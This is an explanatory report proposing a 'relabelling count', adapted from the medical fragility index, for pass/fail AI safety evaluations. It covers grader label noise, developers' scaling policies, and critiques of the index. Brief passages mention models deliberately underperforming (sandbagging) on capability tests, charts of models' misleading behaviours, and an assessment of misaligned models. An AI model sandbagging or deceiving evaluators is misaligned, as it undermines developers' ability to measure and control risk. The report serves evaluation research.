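# A fragility index for pass/fail AI safety evaluations: how many relabelled items would overturn the result

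## What does a pass/fail safety evaluation decide, and which labels does it rest on?

The fragility index, a statistic from medical research, is the smallest number of patients in a clinical trial whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to lose its significance. An index of 2 means that the result would not have been significant if two patients had had different outcomes.

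The fragility index is common in the medical literature. An evaluator can make the same kind of count for an AI safety evaluation, in which people or programs label a model's responses and a rule turns the labels into a pass or a fail. The count is the smallest number of labels that must change to reverse the verdict. This report calls it the *relabelling count*, or R. A limited literature search found no established standard for such a count in AI safety evaluation, though one may exist under another name.

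### From items to a verdict

An evaluation starts with a set of test cases. In a test of whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, each case is a prompt. These sets tend to be small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that the commonly used ones contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some published work used as few as 40. The evaluator sends each prompt to the model and records the response. A grader then labels the response "safe" or "unsafe". The grader can be a person, a test script, a trained classifier or a second language model. A test case, its response and its label make up one graded item.

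The last step applies a rule to the labels to decide whether the model passes. Suppose an invented evaluation has 150 prompts, and a model passes if no more than 5% of its responses are unsafe. Five per cent of 150 is 7.5, so a model can pass with at most seven unsafe labels. If the grader labels six responses unsafe and 144 safe, the model passes. R, the smallest number of labels that must change to overturn the result, is 2, because changing two safe labels to unsafe would bring the unsafe total to eight.

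The pass/fail rule takes only the labels as input, and each label depends on a definition of harm as well as on the response. Beyer and colleagues point out that no universally valid definition exists. Even AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. Two careful graders could disagree about such an item without either making a mistake, so a label that might change is not always wrong.

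R is also computed for a fixed set of responses. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model under several reasonable technical settings, the share of successful attacks ranged from 71% to 85%. Such differences come from how the evaluator ran the test, so checking labels would not reveal them.

### Two kinds of pass

The invented test measures behaviour, and the model passes by giving few unsafe responses. Developers also run tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. In those tests, the items are tasks labelled "solved" or "not solved", and the model passes by solving few of them.

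The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large AI developers, describes several ways to argue that low scores mean acceptable risk. The one that takes the fewest resources is to show that a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer already considers safe. Another is to pick a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as practical laboratory work, and show that the model does not supply it. The one that takes the most resources is to simulate a large part of an attack, with novices attempting the steps with and without the model's help.

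A behaviour test can give an undeserved pass if unsafe responses are labelled "safe", and a capability test can do so if solved tasks are labelled "not solved", as when a script rejects a correct answer because of its formatting. Strict marking of this kind makes a test meant to rule out a danger more lenient, though it seems cautious in an ordinary benchmark, where a high score is good.

A low capability score can mislead even when every label is right. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a model scored low because it refused the questions or because it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). In its chemical and biological weapons tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran several snapshots of the model, including one without its harmlessness safeguards, and reported the highest score among them, according to the system card published with the model. A result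 reported this way rests on the best-scoring snapshot's labels.

One page of Anthropic's Transparency Hub includes both kinds of pass. There, Anthropic charts how recent Claude models score on eight misleading behaviours, where lower is better, and reports its finding that Claude Opus 5.5 does not reach the company's higher risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy.

### Chance, wrong labels and missing patients

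The trial index depends on a p-value. Suppose investigators give a drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another, and fewer patients die in the first group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the drug made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. An evaluator can calculate a p-value in much the same way when comparing how often two models respond unsafely.

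A confidence bound is the more natural tool for a single model held to a threshold. The 150 prompts are a sample of the requests the model might meet, so six unsafe responses, or 4%, is an estimate of the true rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 7.7%. If the true rate were any higher, six or fewer unsafe responses would occur less than 5% of the time. If the rule required the upper bound, and not just the observed rate, to be at most 5%, the model would fail with the same six unsafe labels.

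Beyer and colleagues give a similar example with a two-sided interval. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They think the real uncertainty is larger, since real-world requests do not come from the same simple distribution as benchmark prompts. They also found that researchers rarely reported any uncertainty.

Both calculations assume that the labels are correct. *Label noise* means recorded labels that are wrong, and two rates describe how much of it comes from a grader. Recall is the share of truly unsafe responses that the grader flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe. ("Positive" always means unsafe here.) Suppose that eight of the 150 responses were unsafe, and that the grader's six flags covered five of them and one harmless response. Recall is then 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, and precision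 is 5 out of 6, or 83%. The grader missed three unsafe responses and wrongly flagged one harmless response. Correcting all four labels raises the number of responses labelled unsafe from six to eight, which changes the pass to a fail.

In clinical trials, some patients are *lost to follow-up*, meaning the investigators never learn their outcomes. Readers often compare a trial's fragility index with the number of patients lost. If the index is 3 and 20 patients were lost, their unknown outcomes could have been enough to remove the statistical significance. An evaluator of an AI model usually has a label for every response, but some of the labels are wrong, so this comparison may not carry over.

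### Who certifies a result

In this report, a "certified" result is a verdict that a developer or an assessor relies on. The developer usually reaches this verdict itself, under a safety policy it also wrote, so "certified" does not imply approval by an outside body.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, internal experts draft the risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether it is adequate and on what the company may deploy. The policy requires outside review of the company's regular Risk Reports only in some cases, at a minimum when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the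 conclusions. A trust that oversees the company can also ask for a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the governance research group GovAI, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the new documents "still largely rely on self-reporting".

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published similar frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability assessments in each framework inform the developer's later decisions about safeguards and further development. Anyone outside the company who wants to calculate R therefore depends on what the developer discloses. For a simple threshold on one set of items, they need the number of items, the number labelled unsafe or solved, and the exact rule, not just the word "pass".

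### Binary thresholds after February 2026

R requires a pass/fail verdict, and Anthropic now gives such verdicts less weight than it did. Its earlier policies consisted of if-then commitments, which required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a set level of capability. The company used evaluations to "rule in" or "rule out" a level.

That became hard to do. In a note of 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling the threshold out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced the policy with version 3. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether a model had passed them. It gave the example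 of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but they were too weak to establish that it was high.

R would not help much with that problem. If a model solves nearly every item in a biology test, many labels would have to change before the test could rule anything out. R is therefore large and the verdict is secure, but it is still unclear how much danger the verdict implies.

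Version 3 kept thresholds. In the Mythos Preview system card, the first under the new policy, Anthropic said it must still address whether a model has crossed them, but would put less emphasis on ruling this in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The model had saturated many of the most objectively scored tests, which left Anthropic with noisier evidence, such as performance trends and reports from its own staff. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied its safeguards regardless. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, lists a virology score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80. R would be most useful for a result this close, but the decision about safeguards did not depend on that result.

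The overall assessments draw on much more than test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, the first under version 3, covers all the company's models and assesses their capabilities together with its security controls and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August makes a more elaborate argument. Its chapter on misaligned models sets out eight numbered claims, and the alignment assessment of the models supports one part of one of them. Changing two labels in a behaviour test might reverse that test's verdict without changing the chapter's conclusion.

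A threshold verdict may rest on no labels, which leaves nothing to relabel. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

So R applies more to single tests than to the overall judgement of risk. Single tests still matter to that judgement, and the thresholds remain in force. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model above the threshold for known weapons and below the one for novel weapons, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty".

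### Other measures with similar names

In the machine-learning literature, "fragility index" also has a different meaning. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for a measure of how badly a classifier can go wrong while confident. It compares two classifiers that are each right on three of four examples. One gives its misclassified example a 0.7 probability of being positive, and the other gives its own 0.8. Their accuracy is the same, but the second mistake is more confident. The index measures the risk of such errors and how fast that risk can grow as the data drift away from the sample. It does not count labels and is unrelated to the trial index.

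Two papers use more similar wording. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) assigns a "flip budget" to each of a model's predictions by removing groups of input features, so it concerns the model's inputs rather than a grader's labels. *Position* (2026), on claims that a model is the state of the art, defines the closest measure to R found so far, a "fragility rate". This is the share of model pairs in which the model with the higher average score fails at least one elementary check. Many of the rankings the paper examined depended on a small subset of the datasets. However, the rate describes a whole collection of comparisons and does not give a number of items for any single comparison.

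## How is the fragility index of a two-arm trial calculated, and does it add anything to the p-value?

The trial index needs only four counts and a significance test, less input than the machine-learning measures with similar names. *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues, 2014) introduced the version that most medical researchers now start from. It applies to a trial with two groups of patients (arms) and an outcome that each patient either has or does not have, such as a heart attack within a year. Statisticians call that outcome an event, whether it is good or bad.

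### The algorithm

The four counts make up a two-by-two table, with a row for each arm and columns for the patients with and without an event. An investigator then takes these steps:

1. Calculate the table's p-value with Fisher's exact test. If it is already 0.05 or more, the index is 0.
2. Find the arm with fewer events.
3. In that arm, change one patient from a non-event to an event, which leaves the size of the arm the same.
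4. Recalculate the p-value. If it is still below 0.05, go back to step 3.

The index is the number of patients the investigator has changed when the p-value first reaches 0.05.

Fisher's exact test holds the total number of events fixed and calculates the probability of each possible split of those events between the two arms if the treatment made no difference. The p-value is the combined probability of the observed split and every other split that is no more likely.

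Walsh and colleagues illustrate the index with two invented trials of drugs to prevent heart attacks. In the small one, 1 of 100 patients on drug A has a heart attack, against 9 of 100 on placebo. The splits of ten heart attacks that are at least this lopsided are 1–9, 0–10, 9–1 and 10–0. If the drug had no effect, their combined probability would be 0.018. This is the p-value, and the result is significant. If one more patient on drug A had a heart attack, the split would be 2–9 and the p-value 0.058, which is no longer significant, so the index is 1.

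In the large trial, 200 of 4,000 patients on drug B have a heart attack, compared with 250 of 4,000 on placebo. Walsh and colleagues point out that one more heart attack would barely change the p-value, but they do not give the fragility index. It is 9, because the p-value is 0.049 with 208 heart attacks in the drug arm and 0.055 with 209.

| | Drug A trial | Drug B trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each arm | 100 | 4,000 |
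| Heart attacks, drug against placebo | 1 against 9 | 200 against 250 |
| Reduction in risk on the drug | 89% | 20% |
| p-value | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Fragility index | 1 | 9 |

The p-values are almost the same, but the small trial, of drug A, looks better by its confidence interval. The 95% interval for the reduction in risk runs from 14% to 99% for drug A and from 4% to 33% for drug B, so drug A's is further from zero. Walsh and colleagues still think readers should be wary of the drug A result because it depends on one patient. Critics of the index use the same two trials to argue the opposite.

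### Earlier versions and the first survey

The idea is older than the 2014 paper. In 1985 the statistician Stuart Pocock advised scepticism about any significant result that a single event could undo. Alvan Feinstein proposed a "unit fragility index" in 1990. He switched one patient from non-event to event in one arm and one from event to non-event in the other, then measured how much the estimated effect changed. Stephen Walter related this to statistical significance in 1991. Walsh and colleagues instead counted patients, which they considered easier to understand than Feinstein's or Walter's measure.

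They applied it to 399 trials that five leading medical journals published between 2004 and 2010. Each trial had reported a significant yes-or-no or time-to-event result in its abstract. The median trial had 682 patients and 112 events, and the median index was 8. A quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. (The paper gives the highest index as 109 in its abstract and as 808 in its results.)

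Forty of the 399 trials had an index of 0, although all had reported significant results. The investigators in those 40 trials had used other methods, most often an analysis of how long patients went before an event, and Fisher's test on the event counts alone was not significant. An index of 0 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. Walsh and colleagues warn that the index can make a trial look too fragile when the two arms have similar numbers of events but very different timing.

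Walsh and colleagues' most striking real example is LIMIT-2, a trial of intravenous magnesium in 2,316 patients with a suspected heart attack. It found 24% lower mortality with magnesium, with a p-value of 0.04 and a fragility index of 1. Three years later, a trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Walsh and colleagues suggest that clinicians might have hesitated to act on LIMIT-2 if they had known its fragility index. They may be right, but a p-value of 0.04 was already weak evidence, and one case chosen in hindsight cannot show that the index predicts which findings later trials will contradict. Their survey of 399 results did not test this, because it did not track which results were later confirmed.

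Researchers have calculated fragility indices in many specialties. Holek, Bdair and colleagues combined reviews from different fields and found a mean index of 4. *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery* reviewed 84 fragility studies from that specialty alone.

### The reverse index and the fragility quotient

The *reverse fragility index* of a non-significant result is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for the result to become significant. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, give a simulated example in which 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 controls have an event, with a p-value of 0.49. If seven of those 15 controls had not had the event, the p-value would be 0.03, so the reverse index is 7. Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse fragility index shows high fragility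 in Cochrane meta-analyses*, applied the measure to pooled results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20.

The *fragility quotient* is the index divided by the number of patients in the trial. It is meant to make trials of different sizes comparable, but it can reverse their order. The quotient is 1 in 200, or 0.5%, for the drug A trial and 9 in 8,000, or about 0.11%, for the drug B trial. The drug B result is therefore nine times as sturdy by the index, but the drug A result is more than four times as sturdy by the quotient. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who sees only one of them may be misled.

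### Tables for which the algorithm has no answer

For some significant results, the steps above never reach a p-value of 0.05. Heston (2026), in *Nonattainability of the Fragility Index*, gives an example in which all three patients in one arm and 4 of the 15 in the other have an event, with a p-value of 0.043. The three-patient arm has fewer events, so the investigator must add events there, but every patient in that arm already has one.

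In another of Heston's tables, 9 of 44 patients in one arm and 8 of 16 in the other have an event, with a p-value of 0.049. The 16-patient arm has fewer events but a higher rate, 50% against 20%, so each event the investigator adds there widens the gap. The p-value falls to 0.012 after one added event and 0.004 after two, and it keeps falling until all 16 patients have had an event.

The cause is step 2, which compares numbers of events when it should compare rates. Heston listed every possible table with up to 60 patients. The problem first appears at 18 patients, and at 60 patients, 2,390 of the 20,774 eligible tables (11.5%) have no index. Real trials are much less likely to have this problem, because the complete list includes many tables with extremely lopsided arms. In a convenience sample of published trials, Heston found it in 2 of 82 significant results. One was a comparison of angina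 patients in the ISCHEMIA trial, with 2,232 in one arm and 340 in the other. The other compared patients grouped by how well their hearts pumped, not by treatment.

The index can fail to give an answer only when the arms differ in size, so the problem is narrower than Heston suggests in concluding that the index is unsuitable as a universal reporting standard. With equal arms, the arm with fewer events also has the lower rate, and it has enough patients without an event for the investigator to keep changing outcomes until the counts are equal. Each change brings the two arms closer, and the p-value would be 1 at equal counts, so it must pass 0.05 on the way. Walsh and colleagues limited their index to trials that assign patients one to one. An evaluator who gives two models the same number of prompts also has equal arms and will always get an answer.

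The problem also has a simple fix. *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R* (Lin and Chu, 2022) defines the index as the smallest total number of changes, in either arm and either direction, that reverses significance. Under this definition, both of Heston's tables have an index of 1, because changing one event to a non-event in the arm with the higher rate raises the p-value to 0.25 in the first table and 0.10 in the second.

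Alexander and colleagues use the same definition, and one of their examples shows why it matters. In an American study of 1,629 smokers, 102 of the 428 people who had quit later died, against 216 of the 1,201 who had continued. The quitters had fewer deaths but a higher death rate, so adding deaths among them, as the original algorithm requires, would never make the result non-significant. Changing six of those deaths to survivals does, so the index is 6.

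### How much of the index is already in the p-value?

The main objection to the index is that it repackages the p-value and then adds a reward for size. A rough formula shows how far this is true. Take two equal arms in which events are rare, and let *E* be the total number of events. If the treatment makes no difference, the gap between the two arms' event counts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √*E*. Let *z* be the observed gap divided by √*E*. The result is significant when *z* is above 1.96. Each added event narrows the gap by one, so the number of changes needed is about

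(*z* − 1.96) × √*E*.

The value of *z* carries the same information as the p-value. With *z* calculated from the exact p-values, the formula gives about 1.3 for the drug A trial, which had 10 events and a true index of 1, and 8.9 for the drug B trial, which had 450 events and a true index of 9.

For a given number of events, the index is the p-value on a different scale. If two trials have the same p-value but one has four times as many events, its index is about twice as large, because the index grows with the square root of the number of events. The index therefore depends on the number of events as well as the p-value, but any trial report already includes that number.

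The published data fit this. In Walsh and colleagues' survey, the median index was 3 for trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, 11 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 26 for those below 0.001. The index correlated more strongly with the number of events (0.64) than with the number of patients (0.28). Holek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the median index of each review and its median sample size, but medians smooth out the differences between trials, so this correlation describes fields better than individual trials.

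Palmer, a critic of the index, tested the objection in *Randomised Controlled Trials* (2022) by simulating nine kinds of trial a thousand times each. The p-value, the number of patients, the observed effect and the death rate in the control group together predicted the index almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is perfect prediction). This is less damaging to the index than it looks, because the four counts in the table determine both the index and the p-value exactly. Any summary of the table can only make what is already there easier to see. A larger simulation by Carter and colleagues covered 60,000 trials with 100 to 1,000 patients per arm. According to *Reply* (2018), a letter in a medical journal, it showed that a higher index, like a lower p-value, did not indicate a stronger treatment effect.

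### Demanding a high index is a stricter test

Researchers who defend the index accept much of this. Baer, Gaudino and colleagues (2021), in *The Fragility Index Can Be Used For Sample Size Calculations*, write that a higher index "is not conceptually different than a lower p value". Like Alexander and colleagues, they treat the index as a test statistic, a number calculated from the data and used to decide whether a result counts as significant.

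To do so, they make the index positive for a significant result and negative for a non-significant one, which puts the fragility index and the reverse index on a single scale. The simulated trial with a reverse index of 7 has a signed index of −7. A positive index then means the same as a p-value below 0.05. A reader who calls a significant result "too fragile" because its index is only 3 is requiring a higher index, which amounts to a second test with a stricter threshold.

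Baer and colleagues calculated the effects of this stricter test using the plans for FAME, a trial comparing two ways of guiding the placement of stents in coronary arteries. The investigators had expected bad outcomes in 14% of one group and 8% of the other. With 851 patients, the usual test has a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference (its *power*). If the index must also exceed 5, the chance of a false positive falls to 1.3% and the power to 60%. To restore the power, the investigators would need about 48 more patients for each extra point on the median index.

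A stricter p-value threshold would work slightly better than requiring a minimum fragility index. With 1,235 patients and a required index above 15, the false-positive rate is about 0.1% and the power is 48%. An ordinary test with the same number of patients and the same false-positive rate has a power of 54%. Baer and colleagues recommend against using the index as a pass mark, but they still see a use for it in planning, because clinicians find it easier to discuss a number of patients than a probability.

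Palmer also points out that investigators choose a trial's size in advance, to give it a good chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter to patients. A larger trial would expose more people to a possibly inferior treatment. Criticizing a low index therefore amounts to asking for a larger trial, which needs the same justification as any other request for one.

### The critique from paediatric surgery

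The fragility index tends to be higher in larger trials, which matters most in fields where large trials are impossible. Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022), in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, calculated the index for comparisons from 87 publications. The median index was 1.5, and the index fell as the p-value rose (rank correlation −0.71).

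They argue that a well-planned trial will often have a low index, because a trial with just enough patients to detect a worthwhile effect will often end with a p-value not far below 0.05. Many of the conditions that paediatric surgeons treat are rare, which keeps their trials small. One trial of an operation on the fetus for a hole in the diaphragm found that the risk of death was ten times as high with conventional treatment. Its index was only 3, so a reader could call the result fragile despite the size of the effect.

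Schröder and colleagues also show that results with the same index can differ in strength of evidence. The comparisons with an index of exactly 1 had p-values from 0.003 to 0.039. They calculate that the weakest result is about as surprising as getting between four and five heads in a row when tossing a coin, and the strongest as surprising as getting eight. The 0.003 is doubtful because it comes from a comparison of 42 patients, and changing one outcome in so small a group is unlikely to raise Fisher's p-value from 0.003 to 0.05. It probably came from a different test in the original publication. Without it, the p-values still range from 0.01 to 0.039. Some loss of detail is unavoidable when the index is a whole number and most values are small.

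They then point out that drug A's 89% reduction in risk is far more important to patients than drug B's 20% reduction, yet drug B's trial has the higher index. Potter (2020), in *Dismantling the Fragility Index*, reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the probability that a treatment works, given the data. If two trials are unbiased and reach the same significance level, the smaller one should not count for less because it had fewer events.

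This argument holds when the recorded outcomes are correct and chance is the only source of error. Walsh and colleagues were worried about errors in the recorded outcomes. One overlooked heart attack on drug A would have been enough to make that trial's result significant, which can't be seen from its p-value of 0.018.

### Can a count of patients be set against known errors?

The best defence of the index is that readers can compare it directly with a number of suspected errors. A p-value measures the role of chance, but Walsh and colleagues note that real trials also suffer from systematic error, for instance when investigators lose contact with patients or when the doctors judging outcomes know who received the drug. They hoped that a simple count would help clinicians consider such problems. If an audit suggests that a trial's doctors misjudged three outcomes, a reader can compare three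 with the index, but there is no direct way to compare it with a p-value of 0.02.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on which outcomes were recorded wrongly. Suppose the investigators in the drug A trial recorded one of the 200 outcomes wrongly, and each was equally likely to be the wrong one. The result would lose significance only if the error was among the 99 patients on drug A with no recorded heart attack. The chance of that is 99 in 200, or about one half, so an index of 1 is a reasonable warning.

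In the drug B trial, nine random errors would be very unlikely to overturn the result. If nine of the 8,000 outcomes are wrong and the errors fall at random, the chance that all nine are among the 3,800 patients on drug B recorded as having no heart attack is about 1 in 800. Most random errors have little effect on the comparison because they add false heart attacks to both arms in nearly equal numbers. By a normal approximation, it would take about 185 random errors to give the result an even chance of losing its significance. But nine are enough if they all favour the drug. Doctors who know which patients received the drug, and who tend to overlook heart attacks among them, could make errors of that kind.

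The index is therefore a worst case, and several researchers have tried to replace it with a measure of more typical cases. Walter, Thabane and Briel show with examples that the few changes needed to affect significance may be unlikely to occur. They would also consider whether the effect is clinically important and whether small changes in the data alter its estimated size. In *Fragility indices for only sufficiently likely modifications*, Baer, Gaudino and colleagues count only changes in outcome that are reasonably likely for the patient concerned.

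Alexander and colleagues address the choice of which patients' outcomes to change. In their simulated trial, all seven patients whose outcomes had to change came from the 15 controls with an event, who made up 1.9% of the participants. Their *stochastic fragility index* is the smallest group size at which a randomly picked group of participants has a more than 50% chance of containing people whose changed outcomes could reverse the result. For the study of smokers, the ordinary index is 6 and the stochastic index is 21.

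They also apply the idea to the American presidential election of 2000. Al Gore would have won if 538 more people in Florida had voted for him. A random group of registered voters nationwide would need about 30,000 people to have an even chance of including 538 Floridians who had not voted. This version is still partly a worst case, because it allows the most damaging changes within each group.

The usual comparison of the index with the number of patients lost to follow-up can also mislead. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, describe an invented trial with an index of 4 in which adding four lost patients, two to each arm, raises the p-value to at most 0.023.

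A study can be flawed even when its outcome data are accurate. The study of smokers recorded every death correctly but seemed to show that quitting raised the risk of death, with a p-value of 0.01. When Alexander and colleagues accounted for how many years each person had smoked, the p-value rose to 0.41. Even a much higher fragility index would not have protected against this error. Potter recommends separate *sensitivity analyses*, in which investigators change one assumption at a time and recalculate the result.

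The defence still holds in one situation, when investigators know the maximum number of errors but not where they are. If they knew exactly which outcomes were wrong, they could correct them and repeat the test without needing an index. If they knew only the error rate, they would have to make assumptions about where the errors fell. But if an audit shows that at most three outcomes in a trial are wrong and the index is 4, no arrangement of those errors can account for the significant result. A p-value does not provide that guarantee. The guarantee requires Lin and Chu's definition, which covers changes in both arms and both directions, because the original algorithm tries only one kind of change and could miss a smaller set of changes that would overturn the result.

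## Does the index assume that outcomes are missing, or that they were recorded wrongly?

The fragility index suits an audit for wrongly recorded outcomes, because the calculation changes outcomes that investigators recorded. But reviewers usually compare the index with the number of patients lost to follow-up, whose outcomes nobody recorded. Many of the trials they review also have censored outcomes, which are neither wrongly recorded nor entirely missing.

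### Censored, lost and wrong outcomes

Suppose a trial follows patients for up to five years to see who has a heart attack. One patient joins late and has been well for three years when the trial closes. Her outcome is *censored*, meaning that the investigators know only that she had no heart attack in those three years. A second patient moves away after a year and stops answering letters, so he is lost to follow-up. A third has a heart attack, but her doctor mistakes it for indigestion and records no event.

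Loss to follow-up and censoring overlap. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) says censoring can happen because the study ends before the patient has had the event, the investigators lose contact, or some other event makes further follow-up impossible. If a trial records the time of each event, the analysis can still use the data collected before the loss, so the patient who moved away counts as free of heart attacks for one year. His outcome would be missing in a trial that checked each patient only once, at the end.

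The standard methods for censored data work only if patients who drop out are as likely to have a later event as those who stay. This is usually true when follow-up ends at a planned closing date, but not when patients leave because a drug is making them ill. *Survival Analysis Part IV* suggests a simple check for a patient in poor health who leaves after four weeks. The investigators analyse the data once with the patient censored at four weeks, and again as if the patient had relapsed then.

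Investigators can count the patients lost to follow-up, but they can't count the errors they failed to notice, because a wrong outcome looks like any other entry in the data. Some outcomes are easier to get wrong than others. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* points out that death is self-evident. A trial in ulcerative colitis, by contrast, may depend on someone judging from a video whether the bowel is inflamed. Clark and colleagues consider death from any cause a more robust outcome than death from one particular disease, since doctors can get the cause wrong.

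### What the calculation changes

Walsh and colleagues started from the patients in each trial's original analysis and kept each arm the same size. In the drug A trial, changing one patient's outcome turns 1 heart attack in 100 patients into 2 in 100, as if an auditor had found an overlooked heart attack. If the investigators instead traced a patient lost to follow-up who had had a heart attack, the result would be 2 in 101.

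The calculation cannot account for censoring, because the two-by-two table does not include time. Even so, 206 of the 399 trials in Walsh and colleagues' survey had time-to-event outcomes. For these trials, they counted all events during follow-up and treated every other patient as a non-event, whether that patient had stayed for two months or five years. Later reviewers used the same method. *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19* says the index for such outcomes was calculated "without considering censoring".

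A lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues use as an example shows how much the timing of outcomes can matter. The cancer returned in 70 of 86 patients who had radiotherapy alone and in 54 of 78 who also had chemotherapy. The median time to relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments. A log-rank test, which compares the groups each time a relapse occurs, gives a p-value below 0.01. Fisher's exact test, which uses only the four counts, gives about 0.10, so the fragility index is 0. The tests differ because most patients in both groups eventually relapsed, and chemotherapy largely delayed relapse rather than preventing it.

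In Walsh and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 206 time-to-event trials (14%) had an index of 0, compared with 12 of the other 193 (6%). The median indexes were similar, at 7.5 and 9 respectively, and they concluded that most results depend more on the number of events than on their timing. That may be true of most trials, but not of the lung cancer trial.

A newer version of the index does use the times. *Statistical Fragility of Findings From Randomized Phase 3 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* (Olsen, Kao and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 73 trials of treatments for children with cancer. In a trial where the new treatment did better, the method moves the patient with the longest recorded time, censored or not, to the other arm. It repeats this until the log-rank test is no longer significant. The median number of moves was 13. However, moving a patient changes which treatment they are counted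 as receiving. It does not fill in a lost patient's unknown outcome or correct a mistake in a known one.

### Why readers compare the index with losses

Researchers have not agreed on how low an index must be before a result counts as fragile. The number of patients lost to follow-up seems to provide a threshold, since it is a count of patients, like the index, and most trial reports include it. *The fragility index* (Suresh, Go and colleagues, 2024), a review of head and neck cancer trials, advises doctors to be wary when this number exceeds the index.

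In Walsh and colleagues' survey, 306 trials clearly reported how many patients were lost to follow-up, and the median was nine. The number lost exceeded the fragility index in 162 of these trials (53%), or in 132 (43%) if we count only losses from the arm with fewer events.

The share was much lower in *The Fragility Index in Multicenter Randomized Controlled Critical Care Trials* (2016), which covered 56 trials with a significant effect on deaths. The number of patients lost to follow-up exceeded the index in only 12.5% of them, although the median index was 2. Losses were probably low because critically ill patients are often still in hospital when the outcome occurs. Olsen and colleagues found losses above the index in 9 of 36 children's cancer trials, but most of the trials they reviewed did not report losses.

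Suresh and colleagues report a higher figure, with the index no greater than the number of participants lost to follow-up in 71 of their 123 trials (58%). But 42 of those 71 trials had an index of 0, so they would have met this condition even if they had lost nobody. Of the 81 trials with an index of at least 1, 29 (36%) met it.

### A lost patient has less effect than a changed outcome

*On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up* (Baer, Fremes and colleagues, 2021) argues that the fragility index and the number of patients lost to follow-up are incompatible. The index counts changes to the outcomes of patients already in the table, whereas finding lost patients would add people to it.

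In an arm of *n* patients with an event rate of *p*, changing one non-event to an event raises the rate by 1/*n*. Adding a lost patient who had the event raises it by (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1), and adding one who did not lowers it by *p*/(*n* + 1). Both of these changes are smaller than 1/*n*.

In Oeding and colleagues' invented trial, treatment succeeds for 40 of 50 patients in one arm and 26 of 50 in the other, and the index is 4. Adding a lost patient to the better arm as a failure has about 78% of the effect of changing an outcome, and adding one to the other arm as a success has about 47%. If both arms lost the same number of patients, it would take eight in total to remove the significance, even if all of them had the least favourable outcome. If they all came from the better arm, it would take six or seven.

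Comparing the number of patients lost with the index therefore tends to exaggerate the risk that their outcomes would have overturned the result. If a trial lost fewer patients than its index, defined to allow changes in both arms and both directions, those patients probably could not have overturned the result, but if it lost more, the comparison doesn't show whether they could have.

The objection is weaker for trials that kept lost patients in the analysis and counted them as event-free. If one of those patients actually had an event, correcting the record changes a non-event to an event and leaves the arm the same size, as in the index. The same is true when a reviewer reduces a time-to-event trial to counts and includes every patient who entered it. In Walsh and colleagues' survey, 210 trials included all randomized patients in the analysis, so many of the lost patients may already have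 been in the tables.

A more direct approach is to add the lost patients, assume outcomes for them and repeat the test. *LOST to follow-up Information in Trials (LOST-IT)*, a research protocol, sets out several possible assumptions. In the worst case, every lost patient in the treatment group had the event and none in the control group did. *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* reports the results of this approach for 91 trials. The worst case removed significance in 33% of them. Under milder assumptions, in which lost patients had one to three times the event rate of the others in their group, the share ranged from 2% to 16%. Even the worst-case 33% is well below the 53% from the simple comparison, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable because Walsh and colleagues studied different trials.

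*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) compares several ways to find the assumptions about missing outcomes at which a time-to-event trial's conclusion would change.

### An index for lost patients

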